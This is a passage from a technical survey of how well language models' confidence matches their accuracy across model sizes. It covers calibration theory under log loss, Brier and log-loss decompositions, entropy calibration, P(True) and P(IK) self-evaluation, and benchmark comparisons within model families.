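Base models are trained to minimize log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual text. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.7 on a set of questions but answers only 60% of them correctly. It could reduce the probabilities of all wordings of its top answer so that they total 0.6, and scale up the probabilities of the other answers so that their total rises from 0.3 to 0.4.

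Lowering the probability on the top answer from 0.7 to 0.6 raises the loss by $\ln(0.7/0.6)=0.154$ on the 60% of questions where that answer is right. On the other 40%, the loss falls by $\ln(0.4/0.3)=0.288$. The average loss falls by about 0.023 per question, although the model's answers are no more accurate.

The same calculation works for any confidence $v$ and accuracy $a$. Multiply the probability of every wording in the top group by $e^t$, then rescale all the probabilities so that they sum to one. The average loss changes by

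$$\Delta L(t)=\ln\bigl(1-v+v\,e^{t}\bigr)-a\,t$$

At $t=0$ the slope of this function is $v-a$. If confidence and accuracy differ, a small step in one direction lowers the loss. If they are equal, the slope is zero, and because the function is convex, no value of $t$ lowers the loss.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove the general result. Let $W_B$ be the set of adjustments that raise or lower the probability of the top group by an amount depending only on its confidence, and write $p_x\star w_x$ for the model's answer distribution after adjustment $w$. Then

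$$p\ \text{is calibrated}\iff \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(y,p_x)]\le\mathbb{E}\,[\ell(y,p_x\star w_x)]\ \text{ for every } w\in W_B$$

where $\ell$ is the log loss. In words, a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its average loss. The theorem holds for any model, any set of questions and any way of grouping the answers.

A second version of the theorem covers models that are only nearly calibrated. For a set of questions with the same confidence, the best adjustment lowers the loss by at least $2(v-a)^2$ per question. Correcting a gap of ten percentage points between confidence and accuracy therefore lowers the loss by at least 0.02, but correcting a gap of one point may lower it by as little as 0.0002. Because correcting small errors may lower the loss so little, the argument gives a reason to expect good but not perfect calibration.

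### The two steps without a full proof

The theorem does not show that pretraining finds the adjustments. That takes two further steps, and both are conjectures with partial support.

One conjecture is that pretraining leaves no easily learned change that would lower a base model's loss. This is much weaker than assuming that the model is the best possible one. Błasiok and colleagues proved a similar result in 2024. If small neural networks can represent a family of changes, then none of those changes would much lower the loss of the best network among slightly larger ones. Real training runs do not search all of those networks, so applying the theorem to an actual language model requires an assumption. That assumption also has to hold for each kind of question on which researchers test calibration, not just for the training text as a whole.

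The other conjecture concerns which adjustments are easy to learn. Lowering the probability of "a Paris-type answer" is a change to whole answers, but a language model chooses one token at a time. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the adjusted probability of the next token $z_i$ is

$$\tilde p(z_i\mid x,z_{<i})\;\propto\;p(z_i\mid x,z_{<i})\,\bigl[1+(e^{t}-1)\,g_i\bigr]$$

where $g_i$ is the probability that the finished answer will fall in the top group if $z_i$ comes next. Reducing Paris from 0.7 to 0.6 requires $e^t=0.643$. If the answer opens with "Paris", it will almost certainly be a Paris-type answer, so that token's probability is multiplied by 0.643. The opening "The" might lead to Paris 70% of the time, so its multiplier is 0.75. The opening "Rome" keeps a multiplier of 1. The software then rescales the results to sum to one.

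A model that already computes $v$ and $g_i$ needs only a small extra calculation to make this adjustment. The proof therefore shows that the adjustment is simple to represent, but whether training would learn it remains unproved.

These steps imply that a base model should be calibrated if it can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts to write. Researchers can test this condition without an answer key, because the model has to predict only that about 70% of its answers would be Paris, not whether Paris is correct. The condition seems likely to hold for short factual questions and to fail for a mathematics problem whose answer takes ten lines of working to reach.

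The condition implies that size affects calibration indirectly, through whether a model can predict its own answers. If a very small model cannot, it may be miscalibrated as a result. Once a model can, the theory gives no reason to expect that making it larger would improve its calibration.

### Tests on models from 0.5B to 72B

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They used four datasets:

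- GSM8K, school mathematics problems
- OpenMathInstruct-2, mostly competition-level mathematics
- TriviaQA, trivia questions
- SimpleQA, factual questions chosen to be hard for earlier OpenAI models

Each prompt included five example questions with answers, which showed the model whether to reply in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or, for mathematics only, with its reasoning written out before the answer (a chain of thought). The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question, on up to 10,000 questions per dataset. Where wording could vary, they used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to extract the answers and group them. They measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE.

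Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. Whether they replied in a phrase or a sentence made little difference, as the theory predicts if calibration depends on meaning rather than wording. Calibration error did not correlate with accuracy, which the researchers used as a stand-in for scale because developers often do not publish how much data and computing power they used. In Anthropic's 2022 size series, by contrast, calibration on multiple-choice questions improved with size. The two studies measure different things, since a multiple-choice answer is a single token and a free answer can take many forms.

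Post-trained models, which are the ones people normally use, did worse. Many were overconfident, with their answers agreeing more than their accuracy justified. To see which kind of training was responsible, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The first was the base model. The second had supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses and uses the same log loss as pretraining. The third had supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

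Training for reward can make a model overconfident. Suppose one answer to a question has a 70% chance of being right and the only alternative has a 30% chance. A model that earns one point for each right answer expects 0.70 points if it always gives the likelier answer, but only 0.58 if it gives each answer as often as it is right. Maximising the reward therefore pushes agreement between the model's repeated answers towards 100%, while the likelier answer is still right only 70% of the time. The log loss would penalise that change. DPO does not use a reward in exactly this form, but it also lacks the property of the log loss on which the theorem depends. Three versions of one model are too few to establish how large the effect usually is. Later work has proposed several remedies.

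Chain-of-thought answers to mathematics problems were also poorly calibrated, but base models erred in the opposite direction, toward underconfidence. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, even when it accounted for only a modest share of the samples. If a model reached the correct answer in 28 of 50 attempts and gave many different wrong answers in the other 22, its confidence would be 0.56, well below the accuracy of its most common answers. This underconfidence does not harm rejection if the model's samples still agree less on harder questions.

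The researchers also tested the condition itself. They added a small set of trainable weights to each of five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5B to 14B, and trained them to produce the model's usual final answers to GSM8K problems immediately. Across the 15 combinations of model and response style, the better a model could learn to predict its own answers, the lower its calibration error was. Prediction and calibration were both poor in the chain-of-thought cases and when the 0.5B model answered in sentences. The 0.5B result is the only hint in these results that a model can be too small for the mechanism to work. This is a correlation on one dataset, but it is a more specific test of the theory than the general finding that base models are calibrated, and the result could easily have contradicted the theory.

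An overconfident model's calibration error cannot exceed its error rate. A model that is always 100% confident reaches this limit, which is 40 points at 60% accuracy and 10 points at 90%. Larger post-trained models may therefore look better calibrated only because their higher accuracy leaves less room for overconfidence. Nakkiran and colleagues found little relation between accuracy and calibration error apart from this limit.

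Their account may also explain why base language models differ from the image classifiers that Guo and colleagues found to be overconfident. Developers of language models watch the loss on unseen text and stop training before it rises, whereas developers of image classifiers have often cared only about the number of wrong labels and kept training after the loss on unseen images had started to rise.

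The results cover only confidence measured by sampling, so they do not show whether stated confidence is calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues also expect their theory to fail on questions that differ from the training text in the relevant way, such as questions built from common human misconceptions.

### What size can still improve

If calibration is already good in small models, a larger model can improve in two other ways. It can be right more often, or it can sort its right answers from its wrong ones more sharply. The Brier score contains all three qualities, and a formula that *Beyond Confidence* (2026) credits to Murphy (1973) separates them. Sort $n$ claims into groups with the same confidence. Let $n_k$ be the number of claims in group $k$, $p_k$ their confidence, $a_k$ their accuracy and $a$ the accuracy of all the claims. Then

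$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k n_k(p_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}}-\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k n_k(a_k-a)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{base rate}}$$

The calibration term is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. Resolution measures how far the groups' accuracies spread around the overall accuracy, so higher is better. The base-rate term is the Brier score a model would get by giving every claim the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy.

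Suppose three models are all perfectly calibrated. Model C assigns every claim a confidence of 0.6. Model D assigns 0.95 to half its claims and 0.25 to the rest. Model E is a larger version of D that has learned more about the difficult half, so it assigns those claims 0.65 instead of 0.25.

| | Model C | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Calibration term | 0 | 0 | 0 |
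| Resolution | 0 | 0.1225 | 0.0225 |
| Base-rate term | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.1175 | 0.1375 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Retained accuracy after withholding half | 60% on average | 95% | 95% |

C and D are equally accurate and equally well calibrated, but rejecting low-confidence claims improves accuracy only for D. Their Brier scores differ only because of D's resolution of 0.1225.

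E is the better model for nearly any user, since its retained accuracy is at least as high as D's at every rejection ratio. But its AUROC is worse, as it was for the large model in the 100-question comparison, and this time its Brier score is worse too. D assigns most of its answers to difficult questions a high probability of being wrong, while E answers about two-thirds of those questions correctly but its confidence doesn't separate the right answers from the wrong ones. The two Brier scores also measure predictions of different events, because each model is predicting whether its own answers are correct.

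The calibration argument predicts that a base model's confidence will match its accuracy, but not how much that confidence will vary from claim to claim. We therefore can't use it to predict whether a larger model will be better at separating true claims from false ones.

Measurements on language models also show that calibration and resolution can vary separately. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* found ECEs between 0.036 and 0.043 for stated confidence, an internal signal and consensus between answers, and the differences could easily have been chance. Yet consensus had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. The comparison is imperfect because the ECEs came from different sets of questions. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) reports a group of scores with relatively high resolution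 but large calibration errors.

The split is exact only when all the claims in a group have the same confidence. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) used ten groups of equal width. The three terms reproduced the Brier score of a probe to within 0.001, but were off by 0.003 to 0.006 for stated confidence, whose values varied more within each group. Small differences in resolution between models may therefore come from the grouping.

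### Better predictions with little change in calibration

A similar split exists for the log loss, and here there is evidence across a wide range of sizes. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, study the loss on the next token $Y$ after a context $X$. For a model whose prediction is $q_X$, it has three parts:

$$L=\underbrace{H(Y\mid X)}_{\text{unavoidable}}+\underbrace{I(Y;X\mid q_X)}_{\text{missed information}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\text{KL}\bigl(c(q_X)\,\|\,q_X\bigr)}_{\text{calibration error}}$$

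The unavoidable part is the randomness that remains even for a perfect predictor, because many sentences could continue in several ways. The middle part is information in the context that would help predict the next token but is missing from the model's prediction. The last part is the distance between the model's probabilities and $c(q_X)$, the frequencies with which tokens actually follow when the model makes that prediction.

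A model that ignores the context and always gives each token a probability equal to its overall frequency in the language has no calibration error. If "the" makes up 5% of tokens, the model gives it a 5% probability every time, and "the" is the next token 5% of the time. But the model's predictions don't reflect how context changes a token's probability, much as Model C's confidence doesn't reflect the differences between its claims.

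Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested for calibration error by fitting corrections that adjust a model's probabilities without using the context. If the probabilities were badly calibrated, a correction should reduce the loss on new text. Across 45 public checkpoints from the Pythia, DataDecide, Qwen and Delphi families, the largest with 72 billion parameters, the reduction was always below 0.34% of the original loss. This test can miss errors that the corrections are too simple to express, so it gives only a lower limit on the calibration error.

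The loss itself changed much more. The Pythia models were all trained on about the same amount of text, so comparing them gives a fairly clean measure of the effect of size. Between 14 million and 405 million parameters, their average loss on recent web text fell from 0.915 to 0.588 nats per byte, a 36% drop. Since the unavoidable part of the loss is the same for every model and the measured calibration error was tiny, most of this improvement must have come from using more of the information in the context.

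The ECE of the most probable next token was also low at every size. It ranged from 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points across ten Pythia models and from 0.6 to 1.3 across seven Qwen2.5 models. Calibration improved slightly with size within the Qwen2.5 family. The largest model's ECE was about 0.8 points lower than the smallest's, though there was no clear difference from 14B to 72B.

These are predictions of web text, where the next token is often a matter of style or grammar. A larger model that predicts such text better has probably learned more facts as well, but the log loss doesn't show whether the gain appears as higher accuracy, as confidence that better separates true claims from false ones, or as both.

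### Entropy calibration of free text

Another line of work asks whether calibration improves with size when a model writes at length. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compare a model's uncertainty about its own text with its loss on human text. For a model $\hat p$ and human text distribution $p^*$, entropy calibration requires

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim\hat p}\,[-\ln\hat p(\hat y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p^*}[-\ln\hat p(y)]$$

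The left side is the model's entropy, the average surprise of text it generates. The right side is its log loss, the average surprise of text that people wrote. Generated text tends to become incoherent when entropy is too high and repetitive when it is too low.

Base models usually start close to this balance and drift away from it as they generate text, because they are then continuing their own output instead of the human text they continued in training. One odd token makes the next prediction harder, so errors accumulate.

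Cao and colleagues use a deliberately simple model to predict whether scale will help. Suppose the $i$-th most common token has a frequency proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, so that a smaller $\alpha$ means more of the text consists of rare tokens. The model trains on $m$ tokens and then generates text by drawing from what it has seen. Whenever it produces a token that it saw only once in training, it derails and its entropy jumps. The chance of producing such a token at each step shrinks with the amount of training data as

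$$P(\text{rare token})\;\propto\;m^{1/\alpha-1}$$

With $\alpha=1.5$ the exponent is −1/3, so ten times as much data cuts the chance by more than half. With $\alpha=1$ the exponent is zero and more data does not help, because a larger training set introduces new rare tokens as quickly as old ones become familiar. Language models do more than copy token frequencies, but Cao and colleagues suggest that facts and ideas may be distributed similarly.

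They then measured the gap between entropy and log loss in base models from four families, with up to 72 billion parameters. The measured $\alpha$ was close to 1 for both kinds of prose and about 1.5 for code.

| Text | Measured α | Predicted exponent | Fitted exponent, older families | Fitted exponent, newer families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 0.918 | 0.089 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
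| Stories | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

The fitted exponents relating the gap to the number of parameters were about −0.05 for prose and −0.3 for code overall. At those rates, a model a hundred times larger would have a gap about 20% smaller for prose and 75% smaller for code. The ordering agrees with the rare-token argument, but three datasets are too few to establish the relationship firmly. The newer families may also have improved faster because of changes in their training data, which most developers have not described in detail.

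Instruction tuning lowers entropy but raises loss on human text, as does sampling with less randomness. The lower entropy helps explain why chatbots can write long, coherent answers even though their base models drift. In some of the largest tuned models, entropy ended up too low.

The good calibration that Nakkiran and colleagues found in small base models can coexist with this slow improvement, partly because they tested short answers, which leave little room for errors to accumulate. Their theory also suggests why training might leave the drift uncorrected. Adjusting the entropy of a whole text without raising the loss requires estimating, for each candidate token, how uncertain everything after it will be. Cao and colleagues prove that this is possible if another model can predict that future uncertainty accurately, but their procedure takes too much computation to use. Because the adjustment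 requires predicting so far ahead, pretraining probably does not learn it easily.

Entropy calibration also does not directly measure whether claims are true. A model that always produces the same false sentence has zero entropy, while one that words a true sentence in many ways has high entropy. The measure compares averages over whole texts and does not score individual claims, so it cannot produce a rejection curve. Exponents near zero for prose mean that larger models drift almost as much as smaller ones when they write freely, but they don't predict whether a larger model will be better at ranking its true claims above its false ones.

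## Token probabilities and self-evaluation across sizes within a model family

*SELFDOUBT* (2026) proposes a confidence score based on how a model hedges and checks itself in its written reasoning. The score's AUROC is 0.77 for Qwen3-4B and 0.84 for GPT OSS 120B. The second model is 30 times larger, but a different company trained it on different text and with different methods, so size may not explain the higher AUROC.

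Comparing sizes within one family avoids most of this problem, because the models normally have similar architectures and training data. It is the cleanest test of scale available, but not a fully controlled one. Developers may give small and large versions different amounts of text or different later training. Small models also fail more often to follow the requested format, and researchers may drop those answers. Most importantly, accuracy changes with size, so when small and large models score their own answers, the sets of mistakes they score are different.

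### Lettered questions and "none of the above"

The idea that larger models are better at judging whether their answers are correct comes largely from Kadavath and colleagues' *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They tested four Anthropic base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. Each was trained on 850 billion tokens, so the number of tokens per parameter fell from about 1,060 for the smallest model to about 16 for the largest.

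The first tests used the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench, a large and varied collection of tests built by many research groups. The prompt labeled each option with a letter and the model replied with a letter, so its confidence was the probability of its most likely letter. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell with model size in almost all cases, and fell further when the prompt included a few example questions with answers. The BIG-bench researchers had already reported that calibration improved with size across a wide range of models.

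The lettered format was important. By default, BIG-bench makes the model write out the full text of an option, and calibration was worse that way. Letters avoid splitting the probability between different wordings of one answer. With letters, the large models were well calibrated even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to attract common misconceptions. (Nakkiran and colleagues found no comparable effect of size in base models' free answers.)

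Calibration got much worse when Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above". Accuracy on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, also dropped sharply. Even the 52B model chose the new option too rarely, and putting 20 examples in the prompt did not help.

Good calibration on multiple-choice questions is weak evidence that a model can tell whether a single claim is true. A model can usually answer these questions by picking the most plausible option, but when "none of the above" is included, it has to judge whether each of the other options is true. Rejecting claims also requires judging truth, because a sentence in a biography has no listed alternatives to compare it with.

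In a side experiment, Kadavath and colleagues tested versions of these models that Anthropic had trained further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people prefer. These versions were very poorly calibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three different tests. With two options, this temperature lowers a confidence of 0.95 to 0.76. That the same temperature worked on all three tests suggests RLHF had mostly made the probabilities too extreme without changing their order. The researchers warn that more intensive RLHF might harm calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

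### P(True) and the model's own answers

P(True) scores one claim at a time. The prompt contains a question, a proposed answer, and the options (A) True and (B) False for labeling that answer. The score is the probability the model assigns to (A).

Kadavath and colleagues first tested P(True), the probability a model assigns to an answer being true, on answers written by people. Half were correct and half were chosen at random from the wrong options. The 52B model was well calibrated except at the extremes, where it was overconfident. It had more trouble judging its own answers, probably because a model tends to produce wrong answers that it finds plausible. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding examples improved calibration more than AUROC, so it would make the probabilities more reliable but improve a rejection curve less.

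Including some of the model's other sampled answers in the prompt helped more. For a question about the third president of the United States, the model might be given five sampled answers (James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson and George Washington) and then asked whether James Monroe is correct. The list shows which other answers the model gave and how often. This improved P(True) substantially on short-answer questions, but less on computer programs and worked mathematics.

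The best-known result comes from Kadavath and colleagues, who sampled models' answers on trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics problems, short Python programs and LAMBADA, in which the model fills in a missing word at the end of a passage. They then kept only the answers that the model rated as more likely true than false, meaning those with P(True) above 0.5. The kept answers were considerably more accurate than the full set, and the margin grew with model size. They took this to mean that as models grow, they improve faster at checking answers than at producing them.

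A growing margin alone does not establish that. Suppose three models check their answers equally well, each accepting 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones.

| Overall accuracy | Accuracy of accepted answers | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 12 points |
| 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| 90% | 97% | 7 points |

The gain more than doubles between the first two models, although both check answers equally well. The gain is small when a model is almost always wrong, because it has few right answers to keep, or almost always right, because it has little room to improve. The smallest models in the study failed nearly every problem on some tasks, so part of the growing margin probably came from higher accuracy alone.

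Another experiment in the same paper is more convincing. Models of each size judged answers written by models of every size, which separates the judge's ability from the difficulty of the answers. Small models' answers were always easier to judge, and larger models were better judges. AUROC still rose with size when each model judged its own answers, so larger models' judgment improved by more than their answers became harder to judge.

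Kadavath and colleagues also sampled many answers to each question and used the token probabilities to estimate the entropy of the model's answers, counting low entropy as high confidence. On Python problems, the AUROC of this score fell as models grew. Larger models solved more of the problems but often wrote several different correct programs, so high entropy no longer indicated failure. P(True) can avoid this problem because it judges a particular answer, regardless of how many other good answers exist.

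### Predicting success before answering

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, the probability that the model knows the answer, called P(IK) for "I know". A system could use this score to decline a question before trying to answer it.

They sampled 30 answers to each training question and marked each one right or wrong. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled as known and 10 labelled as unknown. They added a small output layer to the model and trained the whole model to predict these labels. For testing, a question counted as known if more than half of the sampled answers were right.

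The table gives results for two versions of the 52B model, one trained only on trivia and the other on trivia, arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python. Neither was trained on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K.

| Test questions | AUROC, trivia training | AUROC, four-task training | Brier, trivia training | Brier, four-task training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
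| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The version trained on trivia ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its scores for them were badly calibrated. A system could have used those scores to reject the hardest arithmetic questions, but not with a threshold chosen on trivia. On LAMBADA the scores were too low almost everywhere, and the Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 50% would give. Training on more tasks helped throughout, although on GSM8K the model went from underconfident to overconfident.

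Among models trained only on trivia, larger ones generally had higher AUROC on arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python. The 52B model's P(IK) for an obscure question about a state's rodeo hall of fame rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article containing the answer.

To test whether P(IK) measures only how hard a question is for any model, the researchers compared two 12B models with the same architecture but different training text on trivia questions that only one of them could answer. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only A got right and 0.408 on those that only B got right. Model B's averages on the same two sets were 0.409 and 0.477. P(IK) therefore reflected each model's own abilities to some extent, but the difference was only about 0.06.

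### Token probabilities on 7,731 facts

Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, compared sizes in several more recent families. They used a collection of 7,731 facts covering 60 relations, such as a person's place of death. For each fact, software inserts every candidate answer into the same sentence ("Balach Marri died in Afghanistan", "Balach Marri died in Iran") and computes the log-probability $\ell_i$ of the whole sentence. The candidate with the highest value counts as the model's answer, with confidence

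$$C=\max_i\frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

The model doesn't have to write anything, so a small model cannot lose marks for ignoring the format.

A second score is based on repeating the test with five phrasings of the sentence. It is the sum of the confidences from the phrasings that lead to the chosen answer, divided by five. If three phrasings lead to Afghanistan with a confidence of 0.9 each and two lead to Iran, the score for Afghanistan is 0.54.

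The researchers measured adaptive calibration error (ACE), a version of ECE in which every group contains the same number of answers. The table shows the smallest and largest models from four families. OPT, an older family from Meta, consists of base models, while the other three are instruction-tuned.

| Model | Accuracy | ACE, one phrasing | ACE, five phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 15.6% | 0.299 | 0.116 |
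| OPT 6.7B | 42.8% | 0.154 | 0.024 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 15.5% | 0.395 | 0.125 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 53.9% | 0.193 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 21.6% | 0.247 | 0.083 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 51.0% | 0.114 | 0.034 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 37.6% | 0.170 | 0.036 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.2% | 0.086 | 0.048 |

With a single phrasing, calibration error fell at every step up in size in all four families. Averaging over five phrasings made the differences much smaller. The gap between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models shrank from 0.202 to 0.072, and the ranking of the Llama models reversed. Small models seem especially sensitive to wording, so a single phrasing makes them look more certain of a fact than they are.

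Kissling and colleagues write that calibration improves with size for every kind of confidence they tested, but their table contains an exception. For a score based on the entropy of the five answers, ACE rose from 0.128 to 0.436 across the Gemma 3 sizes and from 0.162 to 0.371 across the Qwen3.5 sizes. The score is one minus the entropy. It isn't a probability and can be negative, so its distance from accuracy is hard to interpret.

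The size of the effect also depends on the number of candidates. For models with fewer than a billion parameters, adding wrong candidates reduced calibration error considerably, because confidence fell faster than accuracy. Calibration error changed less for larger models. A test with four options will therefore tend to show a bigger difference in calibration error between small and large models than a test with 60.

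For the original Gemma 7B, a base model, withholding every answer with a five-phrasing confidence below 0.1 raised accuracy by about 15 points and rejected less than 30% of the facts. The formula for the gain from rejection implies that the kept answers were at least 50 points more accurate than the rejected ones. Since the model's average accuracy was 62%, at most about a quarter of the rejected answers were right. A threshold this low worked because the score drops quickly when the phrasings disagree.

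### Whether higher accuracy explains better calibration

Kissling and colleagues found that models with higher accuracy had lower calibration error. This concerns them because they think the improvement came mainly from the models being right more often, not from their confidence better matching what they knew.

An overconfident model's calibration error cannot exceed its error rate, so their figures allow a rough check of how much of the fall in ACE comes from higher accuracy. With one phrasing, ACE was 47% of the error rate for the smallest Gemma 3 model and 42% for the largest. The shares were 35% and 27% for OPT and 32% and 23% for Qwen3.5. If each family's share had stayed constant, higher accuracy alone would have produced about 89% of the fall in ACE for Gemma 3, 70% for Qwen3.5 and 66% for OPT. Accuracy therefore explains most of the improvement but probably not all of it.

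Kadavath and colleagues, however, found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration error across the BIG-bench tasks. Both findings can be true because the earlier one compares models and this one compares tasks.

| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, history | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Small model, law | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| Large model, history | 70% | 75% | 5 points |
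| Large model, law | 50% | 55% | 5 points |

Within each model, the gap between confidence and accuracy is unrelated to accuracy, because confidence falls as much as accuracy does on the harder subject. Between the models, however, the gap is smaller when accuracy is higher. Higher accuracy could therefore still explain why larger models are better calibrated, even though accuracy and the gap are not correlated across tasks.

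More accurate models can also be worse calibrated. If confidence stayed at 0.7 whatever the model knew, calibration would improve as accuracy rose from 30% to 70%, then worsen as it rose from 70% to 95%. Something similar may have happened in Kissling and colleagues' second test, in which the model chooses between one true and three false continuations of a Wikipedia passage. From Qwen3.5 2B to 9B, accuracy rose from 46% to 59%, but ACE also rose, from 0.189 to 0.284. These numbers would result if average confidence had stayed around 0.3, barely above the 0.25 of a blind guess.

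This may be why studies that compare many models disagree. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) reports that ECE tended to rise with accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.76. *BAS* (2026) finds that larger and more accurate models tended to have lower ECE, with many exceptions. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024) found no significant correlation across 14 chat models. Whether the correlation is positive or negative depends partly on whether the scores in a study are mostly too high or too low, so it is weak evidence of how size affects a model's self-knowledge.

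Brier scores also need care when comparing models of different sizes. Kadavath and colleagues' smallest models were nearly always wrong on arithmetic, Python and GSM8K. A model that is right 2% of the time can get an excellent Brier score of 0.02 by giving every answer zero confidence, so the larger models did not look much better even where they had improved. At higher accuracies, the bias favors the more accurate model, because a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy gets a score of 0.24 at 60% accuracy but 0.09 at 90%.

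One remedy is to compare each Brier score with that of such a constant prediction. This comparison changes how the five-phrasing scores in Kissling and colleagues' study should be interpreted.

| Model | Brier score | Constant prediction | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 0.130 | 0.132 | 1% |
| OPT 6.7B | 0.110 | 0.245 | 55% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.116 | 0.131 | 11% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.084 | 0.248 | 66% |
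| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.113 | 0.169 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.095 | 0.250 | 62% |

The raw scores fell only a little as model size increased, but the improvement over a constant prediction grew a great deal. A model can beat the constant only by giving true claims higher confidence, on average, than false ones. The larger models' confidence therefore carried more information about which facts they had right, so Kissling and colleagues' conclusion seems somewhat too pessimistic. The comparison is approximate because the accuracies are averages over the five phrasings. Accuracy also accounts for some of the trend, because the same AUROC produces a smaller improvement when few answers are right.

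### Ranking in newer families

AUROC is a more direct test. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports it for the Qwen3 family on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 difficult multiple-choice questions. Each model wrote a short explanation before its answer, and the confidence score was the geometric mean of the token probabilities over the whole response. The table leaves out a 30B model with a different architecture. Its fourth and sixth columns are calculated here from the paper's accuracy, ECE and AUROC, using the formula for AUGRC, which is the share of all claims that are false and accepted, averaged over all coverages.

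| Size | Accuracy | ECE | ECE as share of error rate | AUROC | AUGRC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 24.8% | 0.579 | 77% | 0.570 | 0.363 |
| 1.7B | 39.9% | 0.539 | 90% | 0.616 | 0.273 |
| 4B | 52.9% | 0.418 | 89% | 0.654 | 0.197 |
| 8B | 58.7% | 0.363 | 88% | 0.572 | 0.189 |
| 14B | 63.2% | 0.292 | 79% | 0.700 | 0.138 |
| 32B | 69.7% | 0.149 | 49% | 0.688 | 0.112 |

ECE fell with each increase in model size, but up to 14B it stayed close to the error rate, which is the highest ECE an overconfident model can have. Confidence was high for every model, probably because most words in an explanation are easy to predict, and accuracy gradually rose toward it. ECE fell clearly faster than the error rate only at 32B.

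AUROC rose unevenly with model size. The 8B model's AUROC was barely higher than the 0.6B model's, and the 32B model's was no higher than the 14B model's. The drop from 4B to 8B is unlikely to be sampling noise, because a compressed version of the 8B model scored almost the same (0.571). Even so, rejecting low-confidence answers would let fewer errors through with the 8B model than with the 4B model, because the 8B model made fewer errors to begin with. Every other increase in size would also have improved the retained answers.

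The results for the smallest models are less certain than the rest because Tao and colleagues dropped responses that did not follow the required format. For the 0.6B model they dropped up to 5,000, and the remaining questions may not be typical. Across all 80 models in the study, ECE and AUROC were only weakly related, so the steady fall in ECE gives no reason to expect a steady rise in AUROC.

Other recent results mostly favor larger models. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, AUROC rose with accuracy (a correlation of 0.83), but calibration error did not improve. *SanSi* (2026) reports an area under the risk-coverage curve of 14.9% for Qwen3.5-2B and 9.8% for Qwen3.5-4B on 8,879 questions. The larger model's average error on retained answers was therefore a third lower, though its higher accuracy could account for some or all of the difference.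 *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tests models that read both images and text. It reports an AUROC of 0.76 for P(True) on long answers at 26 to 72 billion parameters, where P(True) overtook methods that compare the meanings of sampled answers.

In nearly all of these studies each model judges its own answers, so the mix of easy and hard mistakes changes with size. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, avoided this by giving every model the same 48,680 true and false statements, in eight languages. Their score compares how probable a statement $y$ of $L$ tokens is after an opening such as "The following statement is factually true" with how probable it is after the opposite opening:

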